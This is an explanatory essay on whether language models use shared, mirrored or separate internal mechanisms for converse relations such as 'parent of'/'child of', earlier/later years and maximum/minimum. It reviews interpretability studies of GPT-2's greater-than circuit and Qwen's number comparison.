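# Do language models reuse mechanisms for inverse and converse relations?

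## What converse relations are, and three ways a model could handle them

The converse of a relation is the relation you get by swapping the two things it connects. The converse of "parent of" is "child of", and the converse of "before" is "after". "Mary is Tom's parent" and "Tom is Mary's child" therefore state the same fact. Language models learn from text that contains both kinds of sentence, but the usual training doesn't require them to connect the two. A model might handle "parent of" and "child of" with one internal mechanism, with two mechanisms that mirror each other, or with two unrelated mechanisms. Researchers have looked inside models and found that the answer varies from case to case.

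### Relations, converses and inverse functions

A property, such as being black, belongs to a single thing, while a relation, such as being on top of, holds between things. The converse of a relation R, written R*, holds from x to y exactly when R holds from y to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Relations* (2016) sorts two-place relations by what happens when the two things trade places. "Married to" is symmetric because whenever x is married to y, y is married to x, so the relation is its own converse. "Loves" is non-symmetric because x can love y without y loving x. "Taller than" is non-symmetric and also asymmetric, because if x is taller than y, then y is never taller than x. Only non-symmetric relations have a converse that differs from the relation itself.

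Computer scientists often call a converse relation an "inverse relation". *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms and warns only against confusing either with symmetry. The terms are worth keeping separate, though, because an inverse function requires each item to have exactly one partner in each direction, so that going there and back returns to the start. "The day after" and "the day before" meet this requirement, since going from Tuesday to Wednesday and back leads only to Tuesday, but parent and child do not.

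Ordinary language also has pairs of words that are nearly converses. Efeoglu and Paschke's test questions include a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage, with "child" and "father" as the opposing answers. If Aage is Niels's child, then Niels is Aage's parent, but concluding that Niels is Aage's father also requires knowing that he is male.

Negation, the denial of a statement, is different again. If Anna and Ben are the same height, "Anna is not taller than Ben" is true but "Anna is shorter than Ben" is false. A model that treated "less than" as "not greater than" would be wrong only when the numbers were equal, so a test without equal numbers would not reveal the mistake.

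Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a relation and its converse are distinct. The cat's being on top of the mat seems to be the same state of affairs as the mat's being underneath the cat. Yet "on top of" and "underneath" seem to be different relations, and it seems plausible that no single state arises from two different relations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these three claims cannot all be true. Whether a language model handles a relation and its converse with the same mechanism is an empirical question, because researchers can examine the network's internals.

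### A family of three

Suppose Ann has two children, Ben and Cleo. We can record this in a matrix P, with a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column and a 0 everywhere else.

| P ("parent of") | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning the rows into columns gives the transpose, written Pᵀ, and this is the matrix for "child of".

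| Pᵀ ("child of") | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same step works for any relation on a finite set. It neither adds nor removes information, so the table of parents already contains the table of children.

Multiplying the matrices as PᵀP shows where each person can end up after going up to a parent and back down to a child of that parent. Ben's row in the product is 0, 1, 1, because the trip from Ben can end at Ben or at his sister Cleo. If "child of" were the inverse function of "parent of", every trip would end where it began, and the product would be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The transpose does undo the original for "the day after", whose seven-by-seven matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column.

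The distinction affects what models learn. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial family trees of 1,024 members in which every parent had one child and, with a probability the researchers varied, a second. They trained a small model on paths through each tree with the intermediate stops hidden, then tested it on links it could infer from links seen in the opposite direction. When no parent had a second child, so that parent and child were inverse functions, the model got 99% of these links right. Its score fell to 63% when the probability of a second child was 10%, and to at most 3% when the probability was 75% or higher. Detkov and Thomson suggest that branching adds noise to the rule that following a relation and then its converse returns to the starting person. Real families branch a lot (parents in their Wikidata sample had 2.5 children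 on average), so a good result for successor and predecessor is weak evidence about parent and child.

### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people without a research background, briefly explains how a language model produces text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms what is already at a position. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer,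 the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of these becomes the next token. The model repeats this process for each new token.

A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, which matters for converse relations. When a model processes "Tom's parent is Mary", the vector at "Mary" can take in information about Tom, but the vector at "Tom" can't take in anything from the words after it.

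A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers, of which a circuit might contain a tenth. The obvious way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing what fails. Removing almost anything does some harm, so Li and Subramani also removed random sets of components of the same size and make-up, and counted only the extra damage from removing the circuit.

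Activation patching, a more delicate method, overwrites some of a model's internal activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher saves the vector at one layer and position from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and puts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough of the relevant information to decide the answer. If the answer stays Rome, the information was probably elsewhere.

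"Probably" is needed there because such tests can mislead. Among other problems, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a patched value may not fit its new context, or that redundant circuits may do the same job, so that disabling one changes nothing. The book's standard for strong evidence is that patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

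A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes on the higher layers of several models identified the larger of two numbers written in different notations with over 95% accuracy. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered both to a probe and to the model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

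Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance on a task remains when only the circuit is left working. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compute it from three scores, each of which could be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. One comes from the intact model on a normal prompt. Another comes from the intact model on a corrupted prompt, altered so that the right answer becomes wrong. For the remaining score the model runs on the normal prompt with everything outside the circuit patched from the corrupted run. Then

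faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (normal score − corrupted score).

With scores of 3, −3 and 5 for circuit, corrupted and normal, the result is 6/8, or 0.75. Two tasks can be compared by running one through the other's circuit. Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks, including two that undo each other: writing "2 * 1 + 3" out as "two times one plus three", and turning the words back into symbols. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for these two tasks shared relatively many connections, and each supported the other task relatively well. The result is modest because the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, so in effect they tested only turning "2" into "two" and the reverse. Kisako and colleagues also caution that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the performance.

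### Shared, mirrored or separate

Three hypothetical models correctly complete every prompt like "Of 32 and 47, the larger is" and "Of 32 and 47, the smaller is".

The difference model subtracts the second number from the first for both questions and gets −15. Because the result is negative, the model picks the second number when asked for the larger and the first when asked for the smaller. This is a shared mechanism because both relations use the same internal result.

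The twin model has two subtractors. For "larger" it subtracts the second number from the first and gets −15, and for "smaller" it subtracts the first from the second and gets 15. In both cases it then picks the first number if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The two results differ only in sign. This is an example of a mirrored mechanism, in which a fixed transformation, such as changing the sign or transposing a matrix, turns one computation into the other.

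The lookup model has two tables, one listing the larger number of every pair and one listing the smaller. For two-digit numbers, each table needs 8,010 entries, one for every ordered pair of different numbers. If someone changed the entry for 32 and 47 in the "larger" table to 32, the model would give 32 as both the larger and the smaller number. The two lookups are separate mechanisms because neither computation can be obtained from the other, and changing one doesn't affect the other.

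Ordinary questions cannot distinguish the three models, since all of them give the right answers. Interventions can.

| Experiment | Shared | Mirrored | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate a component that one task needs | Both tasks fail | Both fail if the component belongs to a common part; otherwise only one does | Only that task fails |
| Patch an internal result from one task into the other | It works unchanged | It works after the transformation, and misleads without it | No systematic effect |
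| Train a probe on one task and use it on the other | It works unchanged | It is reliably wrong until someone transforms it | It does about as well as guessing |
| Teach a new fact in one direction | The model knows it both ways | The model knows it both ways if it derives one direction from the other | The model knows it only as taught |

The patching row is the most informative. Suppose an experimenter runs the "larger" question on 60 and 47, saves the internal result, 13, and patches it into the "smaller" question about 32 and 47. In the difference model, 13 means that the first number is larger, so the model picks the second and its answer changes from 32 to 47. In the twin model, the "smaller" question already had a positive result, 15, so replacing it with 13 doesn't change the answer. If the experimenter reverses the sign of 13 before patching, the twin model's answer changes to 47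 as well. An experimenter who tried only the plain patch would conclude that the twin model's two computations were unrelated.

For a similar reason, ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing one of the twin model's subtractors leaves the other question unaffected, and so does deleting one of the lookup model's tables, so this test can't distinguish the two models. Probes are better here, provided that researchers don't discard low scores. On a two-way question, a probe trained on one task that gets 5% right on the converse task has found the same information as one that gets 95% right, with the sign reversed.

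For stored facts, the forward direction is the one in which training stated the fact, and the reverse direction is the opposite. Suppose a model learns from "Tom's parent is Mary" and someone then asks it who Mary's child is. A shared mechanism would produce the answer. A mirrored mechanism would too if it derives one direction from the other when the question is asked, but not if it only stores two matching copies, because training on one copy doesn't update the other. With separate mechanisms, the model could not answer. Many models do fail in this way, which researchers call the reversal curse.

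Each hypothesis has some support. *DiffER* (2026), a paper on that failure, argues that models treat a relation and its converse as independent surface patterns. In support of the mirrored hypothesis, *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that in some trained models the transpose of a relation's matrix gives the converse. Detkov and Thomson use a simplified linear model to show how a mirrored mechanism would carry a fact from a relation to its converse. Let a vector x stand for each place, and let the matrices L and R stand for a step left and a step right. If training has made RL = I, the identity, then observing once that a step left from t leads to s, or x_s = L x_t, also determines the reverse step, because R x_s = RL x_t = x_t. Their argument requires an inverse function, so it would fail in cases like the Ann, Ben and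 Cleo example.

### Different answers at different stages and levels

The difference model uses the same subtraction for both questions but interprets the sign in opposite ways at the end, so even in this toy case, whether the two tasks share a mechanism depends on the stage. It helps to ask separately about reading the input, doing the computation and choosing the output. All three imaginary models could read the digits of 32 and 47 in the same way for both questions, and a patch or probe applied that early would then suggest sharing even in the lookup model.

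Real models have stages like these. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, patched activations from a prompt asking for the maximum of 60 and 10 into one asking for the maximum of 3 and 10. The model then answered 3 instead of 10. The patch carried over the information that the first number was larger, and a later stage took the number itself from the prompt.

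Two tasks can also share components only because they produce the same outputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes components that partly carry over between two tasks, both answered with yes or no. The paper acknowledges that its comparison therefore cannot distinguish a shared way of weighing the evidence from a shared way of producing yes and no. Many experiments on "greater than" and "less than" have the same problem.

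The opposite mistake is also possible, because two tasks can share a representation but use it differently. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one person or the other. Between 82% and 94% of the relational signal in the middle layers, measured as energy, stayed the same regardless of which person the question was about. Yet when Shu applied one fixed vector at one fixed strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B, it pushed the model's choice in opposite directions in two sets of prompts with different answer words. The effect depended on what the later layers did with the vector. In such a case, finding the same direction in two tasks does not show whether it plays the same role in both.

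The level of description matters as much as the stage. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, among them addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. At the level of whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with another. At the level of individual neurons inside the MLP layers, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which probably do general work that almost any task needs. So if "greater than" and "less than" use the same heads and layers, that is only weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because addition and science questions share heads and layers too. The choice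 of method also matters, since the circuits that two methods found for the same task were less alike than the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks.

Sharing can also be partial. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a search for the attention heads behind individual semantic relations that found neither isolated modules for each relation nor one circuit that served them all equally. A pair of converses could also share their geometry and most of their heads, but differ in the few heads that choose the answer.

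This matters to auditors, who can test only some of a model's behavior and must infer the rest. If the model uses one mechanism for both directions, a fault found in one may also appear in the other. If it uses separate mechanisms, finding no fault with "larger" is little evidence about "smaller". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that there is a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Correct answers in both directions do not close that gap.

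## Later and earlier years in GPT-2

"Later than" and "earlier than" are converse relations, so if a war's end is later than its start, its start is earlier than its end. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small handles such pairs of years. The model has only 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, which made it possible to trace the computation in detail. They found a circuit that raises the probability of later years. GPT-2 also uses this circuit in some sentences that call for an earlier year, and so gets them wrong.

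### The task

GPT-2 has to continue the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts of this form, using 120 nouns for things that take time, such as "siege" and "pilgrimage", and start years ending in 02 to 98. They left out years like 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer encodes them as a single token, so the token "17" followed by "00" would never occur in ordinary text.

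To score the model, call the last two digits of the start year YY, and let p_y be the probability that the model gives to the two-digit number y. Then

probability difference = (sum of p_y for all y > YY) − (sum of p_y for all y ≤ YY).

The score is 1 if all the probability goes to valid end years and −1 if it all goes to invalid ones. For example, if after "1732" the years 33 to 99 got a total probability of 0.90 and the years 00 to 32 got 0.08, the score would be 0.82. GPT-2's average score was 0.817, and its most likely answer was valid every time.

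A model that always predicted 99 would do well on this score, whatever the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured how much more probability GPT-2 gave to the year just after YY than to the year just before it. The gap averaged 6 percentage points, so the cutoff moves with the start year. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after YY, perhaps because GPT-2 learned from its training text how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

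### Tracing the circuit

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything downstream of it. Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which changes the output only along chosen routes. For instance, MLP 10 affects the prediction both directly and through layer 11, the last layer (counting from 0). To test whether the direct route matters, an experimenter can send the final prediction step MLP 10's output from a different prompt, while layer 11 still receives the original output, and see whether the prediction changes.

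The different prompt was always the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Almost every year comes after 01, so a component that normally makes the years after 32 more likely will also make 02 to 32 more likely when its input comes from this prompt, and the score drops.

Hanna and colleagues started at the output and patched all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 1 of layer 9 had the largest direct effects. The MLPs cannot directly access the start year because it is several tokens back. By patching the routes into the MLPs, the researchers found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that carry information about the year to them.

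At the last position, the heads attend to YY, the final two digits of the start year. When the researchers used a technique called the logit lens to translate the heads' outputs into vocabulary, the token YY stood out. MLPs 9 and 10 raise exactly the years above YY, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route lowered performance by 14%, and patching its indirect routes lowered it by 39%. If the start year is 1732, the heads copy "32" to the final "17", and the MLPs there raise 33 and the numbers that follow.

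The neurons in MLP 10 make the comparison together rather than individually. Each of the 3,072 neurons has a fixed pattern of years that it raises or lowers, and the start year changes only how strongly the neuron applies that pattern. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of "greater than", and including more neurons makes it more precise.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real prompt and gave the rest of the model the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the intact model's. When they swapped the prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that invalid years got more probability than valid ones. This makes sense because the circuit was now raising the probability of years after 01, many of which came before the real start year.

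### Reversing the question

Hanna and colleagues then tested GPT-2 on other sentences. For most of these, they also measured how much of the model's behaviour remained when only the year circuit received the real prompt.

| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-2's answer | Components behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit (98.8% survived) |
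| A price range starting at 17YY dollars | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit (88.9%) |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit plus MLP 7 and two heads (90.3%) |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Below YY | Above YY | Year circuit (over 90%) |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Below YY | Above YY | Year circuit (over 90%) |
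| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Above YY | YY | Other heads and MLPs |

Swapping "started" and "ended" reverses the question. If a war ended in 1732, it began that year or earlier, but GPT-2 favours later years. The same circuit causes this error. When Hanna and colleagues disrupted parts of it with the 01 prompt, GPT-2 answered the reversed question better.

The BC prompt tests a case where later years have smaller numbers. For a war that began in 732 BC, GPT-2 still assigns more probability to larger numbers, which are dates before the war began. This suggests that the circuit tracks the size of the numbers and does not separately represent order in time. The price prompt also supports this interpretation. However, the letters "BC" may have had no effect.

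The correct continuation of the last prompt, "1732 is smaller than 17", is 33 or above, although the word "smaller" makes it look like a request for a small number. The year circuit would have produced a correct answer, but GPT-2 used a different set of components and repeated 32. It did use the year circuit on another sentence, where the circuit's answer was wrong.

GPT-2 uses the same mechanism for both questions, including the part it should reverse. Its heads fetch YY and its MLPs make the numbers above it more likely, whichever verb comes second in the sentence. Unlike the imaginary difference model, it has no final step that uses a shared result in opposite ways for the two questions. To reverse the mechanism, the MLPs would need to make the numbers below YY more likely when the missing year is the start year. The architecture would allow this, because "started" comes before the final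 "17" and the last position can attend to it.

The year circuit accounts for nearly all of GPT-2's behaviour both when "ended" comes second and when "started" does, so the two tasks appear to share a mechanism. That mechanism gives wrong answers in one of the tasks, which a comparison of circuits alone would not have revealed.

GPT-2 may not treat the reversed sentence as a separate task. Hanna and colleagues also gave the model random sequences of years, where any continuation was acceptable. After a short sequence, it mostly produced a number larger than the last one, and this preference faded to an even split only when the sequence contained 20 years. The year circuit was also responsible for this behaviour. GPT-2 could be favouring larger numbers almost by default when it sees one year and the beginning of another.

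### How far the result goes

The main limit of this result is that GPT-2 small cannot do "less than". Researchers cannot compare its circuits for correct earlier and later years, because it doesn't seem to have one for earlier years. Hanna and colleagues warn that a task the model cannot solve may have no circuit to find. Their result therefore shows that a model can apply a mechanism to the converse of the relation it serves and get the wrong answer, but not how a model that gets both directions right implements them.

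The tests of generalisation are also limited. Hanna and colleagues call them primarily qualitative, and each task uses a single sentence template. For "17YY is smaller than 17", they published GPT-2's output probabilities but not which components produced them, so it is hard to say what the model was doing when it repeated YY.

Hanna and colleagues left open whether the circuit compares numbers in any general way. The MLPs could hold something like a lookup table, with a memorised list of later years for each YY. The model's representations of the years lie in numerical order, which would suit a real comparison. But removing the dimensions that carry this order changed little, and erasing the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation,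 and they count GPT-2's failure at "less than" as evidence against a general mechanism. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since a model with a general sense of numerical order should be able to use it in both directions.

### Later work on the same circuit

Several groups have since found a similar circuit using other tools. In the larger GPT-2 medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes heads that attend to the last two digits of the start year and late MLPs that do most of the comparison. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces an MLP with a larger set of sparse features that are easier to interpret. In GPT-2 small, this method gave most weight to features of MLP 10 that get their input through head 1 of layer 9, as in the original circuit.

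The exact list of heads is less certain. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a different set, which scored 0.761 with all the MLPs left in place, compared with 0.768 for the heads that Hanna and colleagues chose by hand. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the components into finer directions and could remove about 95% of these directions while keeping the output probabilities fairly close to the original. However, the exact-match score was only 0.33, so the pruned model only roughly reproduces the original.

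Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closest to covering the converse, "less than". Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for the features that most influenced GPT-2's prediction after "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Most favoured large numbers, but one favoured small numbers and suppressed large ones. That feature is active only for start years below 27 and promotes roughly the same low range, so it doesn't compute "less than YY". Goodfire suggests that it may detect contexts where small numbers are common. Another feature affected the prediction only when the start year was 11, which fits the lookup-table view. Goodfire chose all the features from that one prompt, and cautions that some could be distractors.

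The circuit also partly survives compression. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, keeps 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the task. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 attends to the prompt in almost the same pattern as head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2 (mean correlation 0.945). They did not verify the rest of the chain, from reading the year to producing the answer.

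Results vary more in other model families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which gave a valid year 99.6% of the time. Removing the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the start year reduced accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 5 points in OLMoE 1B-7B and less than one point in OLMo 1B, although in OLMo the margin between valid and invalid years shrank. The ablations left the MLPs intact, and in GPT-2 the MLPs do the comparing, so the three models may be more alike than they appear here. Still, findings about GPT-2's heads don't reliably carry over to the heads of other models.

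The original prompt does not work on some newer models. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B. Llama splits a year into three digits and then one, so its training presumably never included a two-digit "17" followed by another two-digit number, and it produces blank space instead.

All this work uses prompts whose answer is a later year. The evidence for the finding about reversed prompts still seems to come only from the 2023 experiments.

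### "Before" and "after" in larger models

No mechanistic study seems to have compared "before" with "after" in a larger language model. The existing work consists of behavioural tests and some research on how models represent time.

The behavioural tests show that models often fail to connect "before" and "after". *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions, one with each word, so the correct answers always differed. One model that was much more consistent than the others still gave the same answer to both questions in about 27% of cases. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, improved consistency by having the model consider altered versions of a question as well as the original.

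Some other models make errors that resemble GPT-2's. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gave models a short text and asked which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got over 85% of the questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly worked out which event came first but then gave that event as its answer. The error was in choosing the output, which is the stage where GPT-2 lacks a reversal. However, a written explanation is weak evidence about a model's internal components, so the parallel is only suggestive.

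Newer models vary widely in how consistently they label a relation and its converse. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives and asked five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to label the relation between every pair of events in both directions. The models chose from 13 relations between stretches of time, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". Among pairs that received both labels, the two were not converses of each other in 0.3% to 37.6% of cases, depending on the model.

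Consistency was a weak indicator of correctness. Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to make each set of answers consistent with as few changes as it could find, and this barely changed accuracy on the relations that the models had answered. A low rate of violations is also not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the models wrote both labels in one long table and could look back at "A is before B" and convert it when they reached "B is after A".

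Most mechanistic work on time has addressed questions other than how models order events. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) describes "temporal heads", attention heads that help a model recall facts tied to a particular time, a task that does not require putting two events in order. A follow-up, *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), found three such heads in Gemma 2 2B but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

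Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the full text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked whether one had appeared before the other. Accuracy reached 70% or more when the passages were far apart. It hardly changed when they shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models were not relying on the plot. They traced the ability to a single attention head, which retrieves a one-dimensional signal of each passage's position in the text.

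A model could use such a signal for both "before" and "after", comparing the two positions once and answering either question from the result, as the difference model does with its numbers. The experiment tested only "before" questions, and only about order in the text, which can differ from the order of events in a story. Patching the signal from a "before" question into an otherwise identical "after" question would show whether the model uses the same signal for both.

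## Which of two numbers is larger, in recent models

GPT-2 small fails at "less than", but newer models compare numbers with few errors. Researchers have traced in some detail how one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finds the larger of two numbers. The model computes a single internal result that depends on which number is larger. That result would also be enough to find the smaller number, but nobody seems to have tested whether the model uses it that way. Models from other families may compare numbers differently.

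### How Qwen finds the maximum

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen a worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". Qwen completes the sentence correctly for every ordered pair of different two-digit numbers. Its residual stream holds 3,584 values at each position, but the comparison depends on only a few directions in that space. For 99 and 61, it goes like this:

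1. By layer 13, the size of each number lies along one direction at that number's own position. The value rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, so as an illustration we can use base-10 logarithms, 2.00 for 99 and 1.79 for 61.
2. In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the first number's value to the position of the second. The head attends to the first number whatever its size.
3. The copied value arrives along a new direction, almost at right angles to the second number's direction, and the model adds the two together. The pair is now a point in a plane, here (2.00, 1.79).
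4. Some MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers, but only within a limited range, and others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers.
5. The layer 15 neurons write the outcome along a single direction. A value at one end means that the first number is larger, and a value at the other end means that the second is.

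In symbols, step 3 produces

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ turn them into sizes, and v₁ and v₂ are the two directions. A straight line across this plane would separate the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. Qwen nevertheless does the comparison piecemeal, with an important part falling to just 12 of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLP layers.

For the prompt "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", Qwen's point in the plane is (1.08, 1.79), and the layer 15 result favours the second number. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced the value for 12 with the value for 99 from the other prompt, the point moved to (2.00, 1.79) and Qwen answered 12. As in the earlier example with 60 and 10, the patch changed only which position Qwen chose.

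They ran 400 such tests for each position, always replacing the larger number with one smaller than both. A patch succeeded if it made Qwen give that smallest number as the maximum.

| Direction patched | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| First number's size, at its own position (layer 13) | 94% | not tested |
| First number's size, in the output of head 14 (layer 14) | 46% | 0% |
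| Second number's size (layer 13) | 0% | 78.5% |
| The whole plane (layer 14) | 81% | 94% |
| Outcome of the comparison (layer 15) | 100% | 65% |

The account predicts the zeros, since a direction that carries one number should not matter when only the other has changed. The 46% for head 14 suggests that this head is not the only route. When Hindupur and colleagues patched the same direction in the residual stream just after the attention heads, the success rate rose to 71%. They fitted the layer 15 direction to cases where the first number changed, which may be why it works less well for the second.

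These patches show that the directions can control the answer, but not that Qwen needs them, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found several of the directions with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. The search can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use, although the matching evidence from heads and neurons makes this less of a worry. The numbers in each test also differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, so the patches provide little evidence about pairs like 61 and 62.

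### Could the same result give the minimum?

If the two numbers differ, the one that isn't larger is smaller. So Qwen could answer a "minimum" question by computing the same layer 15 result and picking the other position. It could likewise answer a "less than" question by saying yes where it would have said no to "greater than". Qwen would then be a real example of the imaginary difference model. But this is only a prediction, because Hindupur and colleagues used "maximum" in all their experiments, including in the appendices.

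There is a specific reason to doubt it. In a "maximum" question the larger number is always the answer, so the layer 15 direction could mean either "the first number is larger" or "the first number is the answer". Only a different question can separate the two. Take "The minimum of 12 and 61 is", which Qwen should complete with 12, and patch in the layer 15 value from a "maximum" prompt. The possible mechanisms predict different answers:

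| Source of the patched value | Direction means "first is larger" | Direction means "first is the answer" | "Minimum" uses another mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The maximum of 99 and 61 is" | 61 | 12 | 12 |
| "The maximum of 12 and 61 is" | 12 | 61 | 12 |

If the direction represents "first is larger", both questions use the same comparison, and the word "minimum" takes effect afterward. If it represents "first is the answer", the word has already taken effect by layer 15, perhaps by reversing a subtraction as in the twin model. Both patches are needed because either one alone would give the same result for two of the mechanisms.

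Even a shared mechanism for pairs might not extend to longer lists. With three numbers, Qwen marks at the second and third positions whether that number is the largest so far, and a head in layer 20 later attends to the position of the maximum. The lists 50, 70, 60 and 60, 70, 50 get the same marks, positive for the second number and negative for the third. These marks are enough to find the maximum, which is second in both lists, but not the minimum, which is first in one list and last in the other. To find the minimum, Qwen would need to track something else, such as which number is the smallest so far.

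A theorem points the same way. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, studied a single attention head whose output goes to two simple linear classifiers, one for the minimum of a list and one for the maximum. The head outputs a weighted average of vectors standing for the numbers. If it gives larger numbers more weight, the smallest number contributes little and is hard to recover, and if it favours smaller numbers, the largest has that problem. For lists of n whole numbers between 1 and M, they proved that

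d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋),

where d is the number of dimensions in each vector, p is its precision in bits after the binary point, ℓ is the greatest length a vector may have, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For long lists of large numbers, one head therefore needs many dimensions or very high precision, while two heads can do the job far more cheaply. For two numbers the right-hand side is zero, so the theorem puts no obstacle in the way of sharing.

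A much smaller model shows how the word could act during the comparison instead of after it. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a single attention layer to report the largest number so far in a sequence. It had one trained vector E for each number, and attention from one number to another depended on the inner product of their vectors. Suppose the current number is i and the maximum, j, came earlier. To select j, the model must give it a higher score than i gets from itself:

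E_i · E_j > E_i · E_i.

An inner product is never greater than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so E_j must be longer than E_i. Larger numbers must therefore have longer vectors. By the same argument, a model that reported the smallest number so far would need shorter vectors for larger numbers, so this design could not use the same vectors for both tasks.

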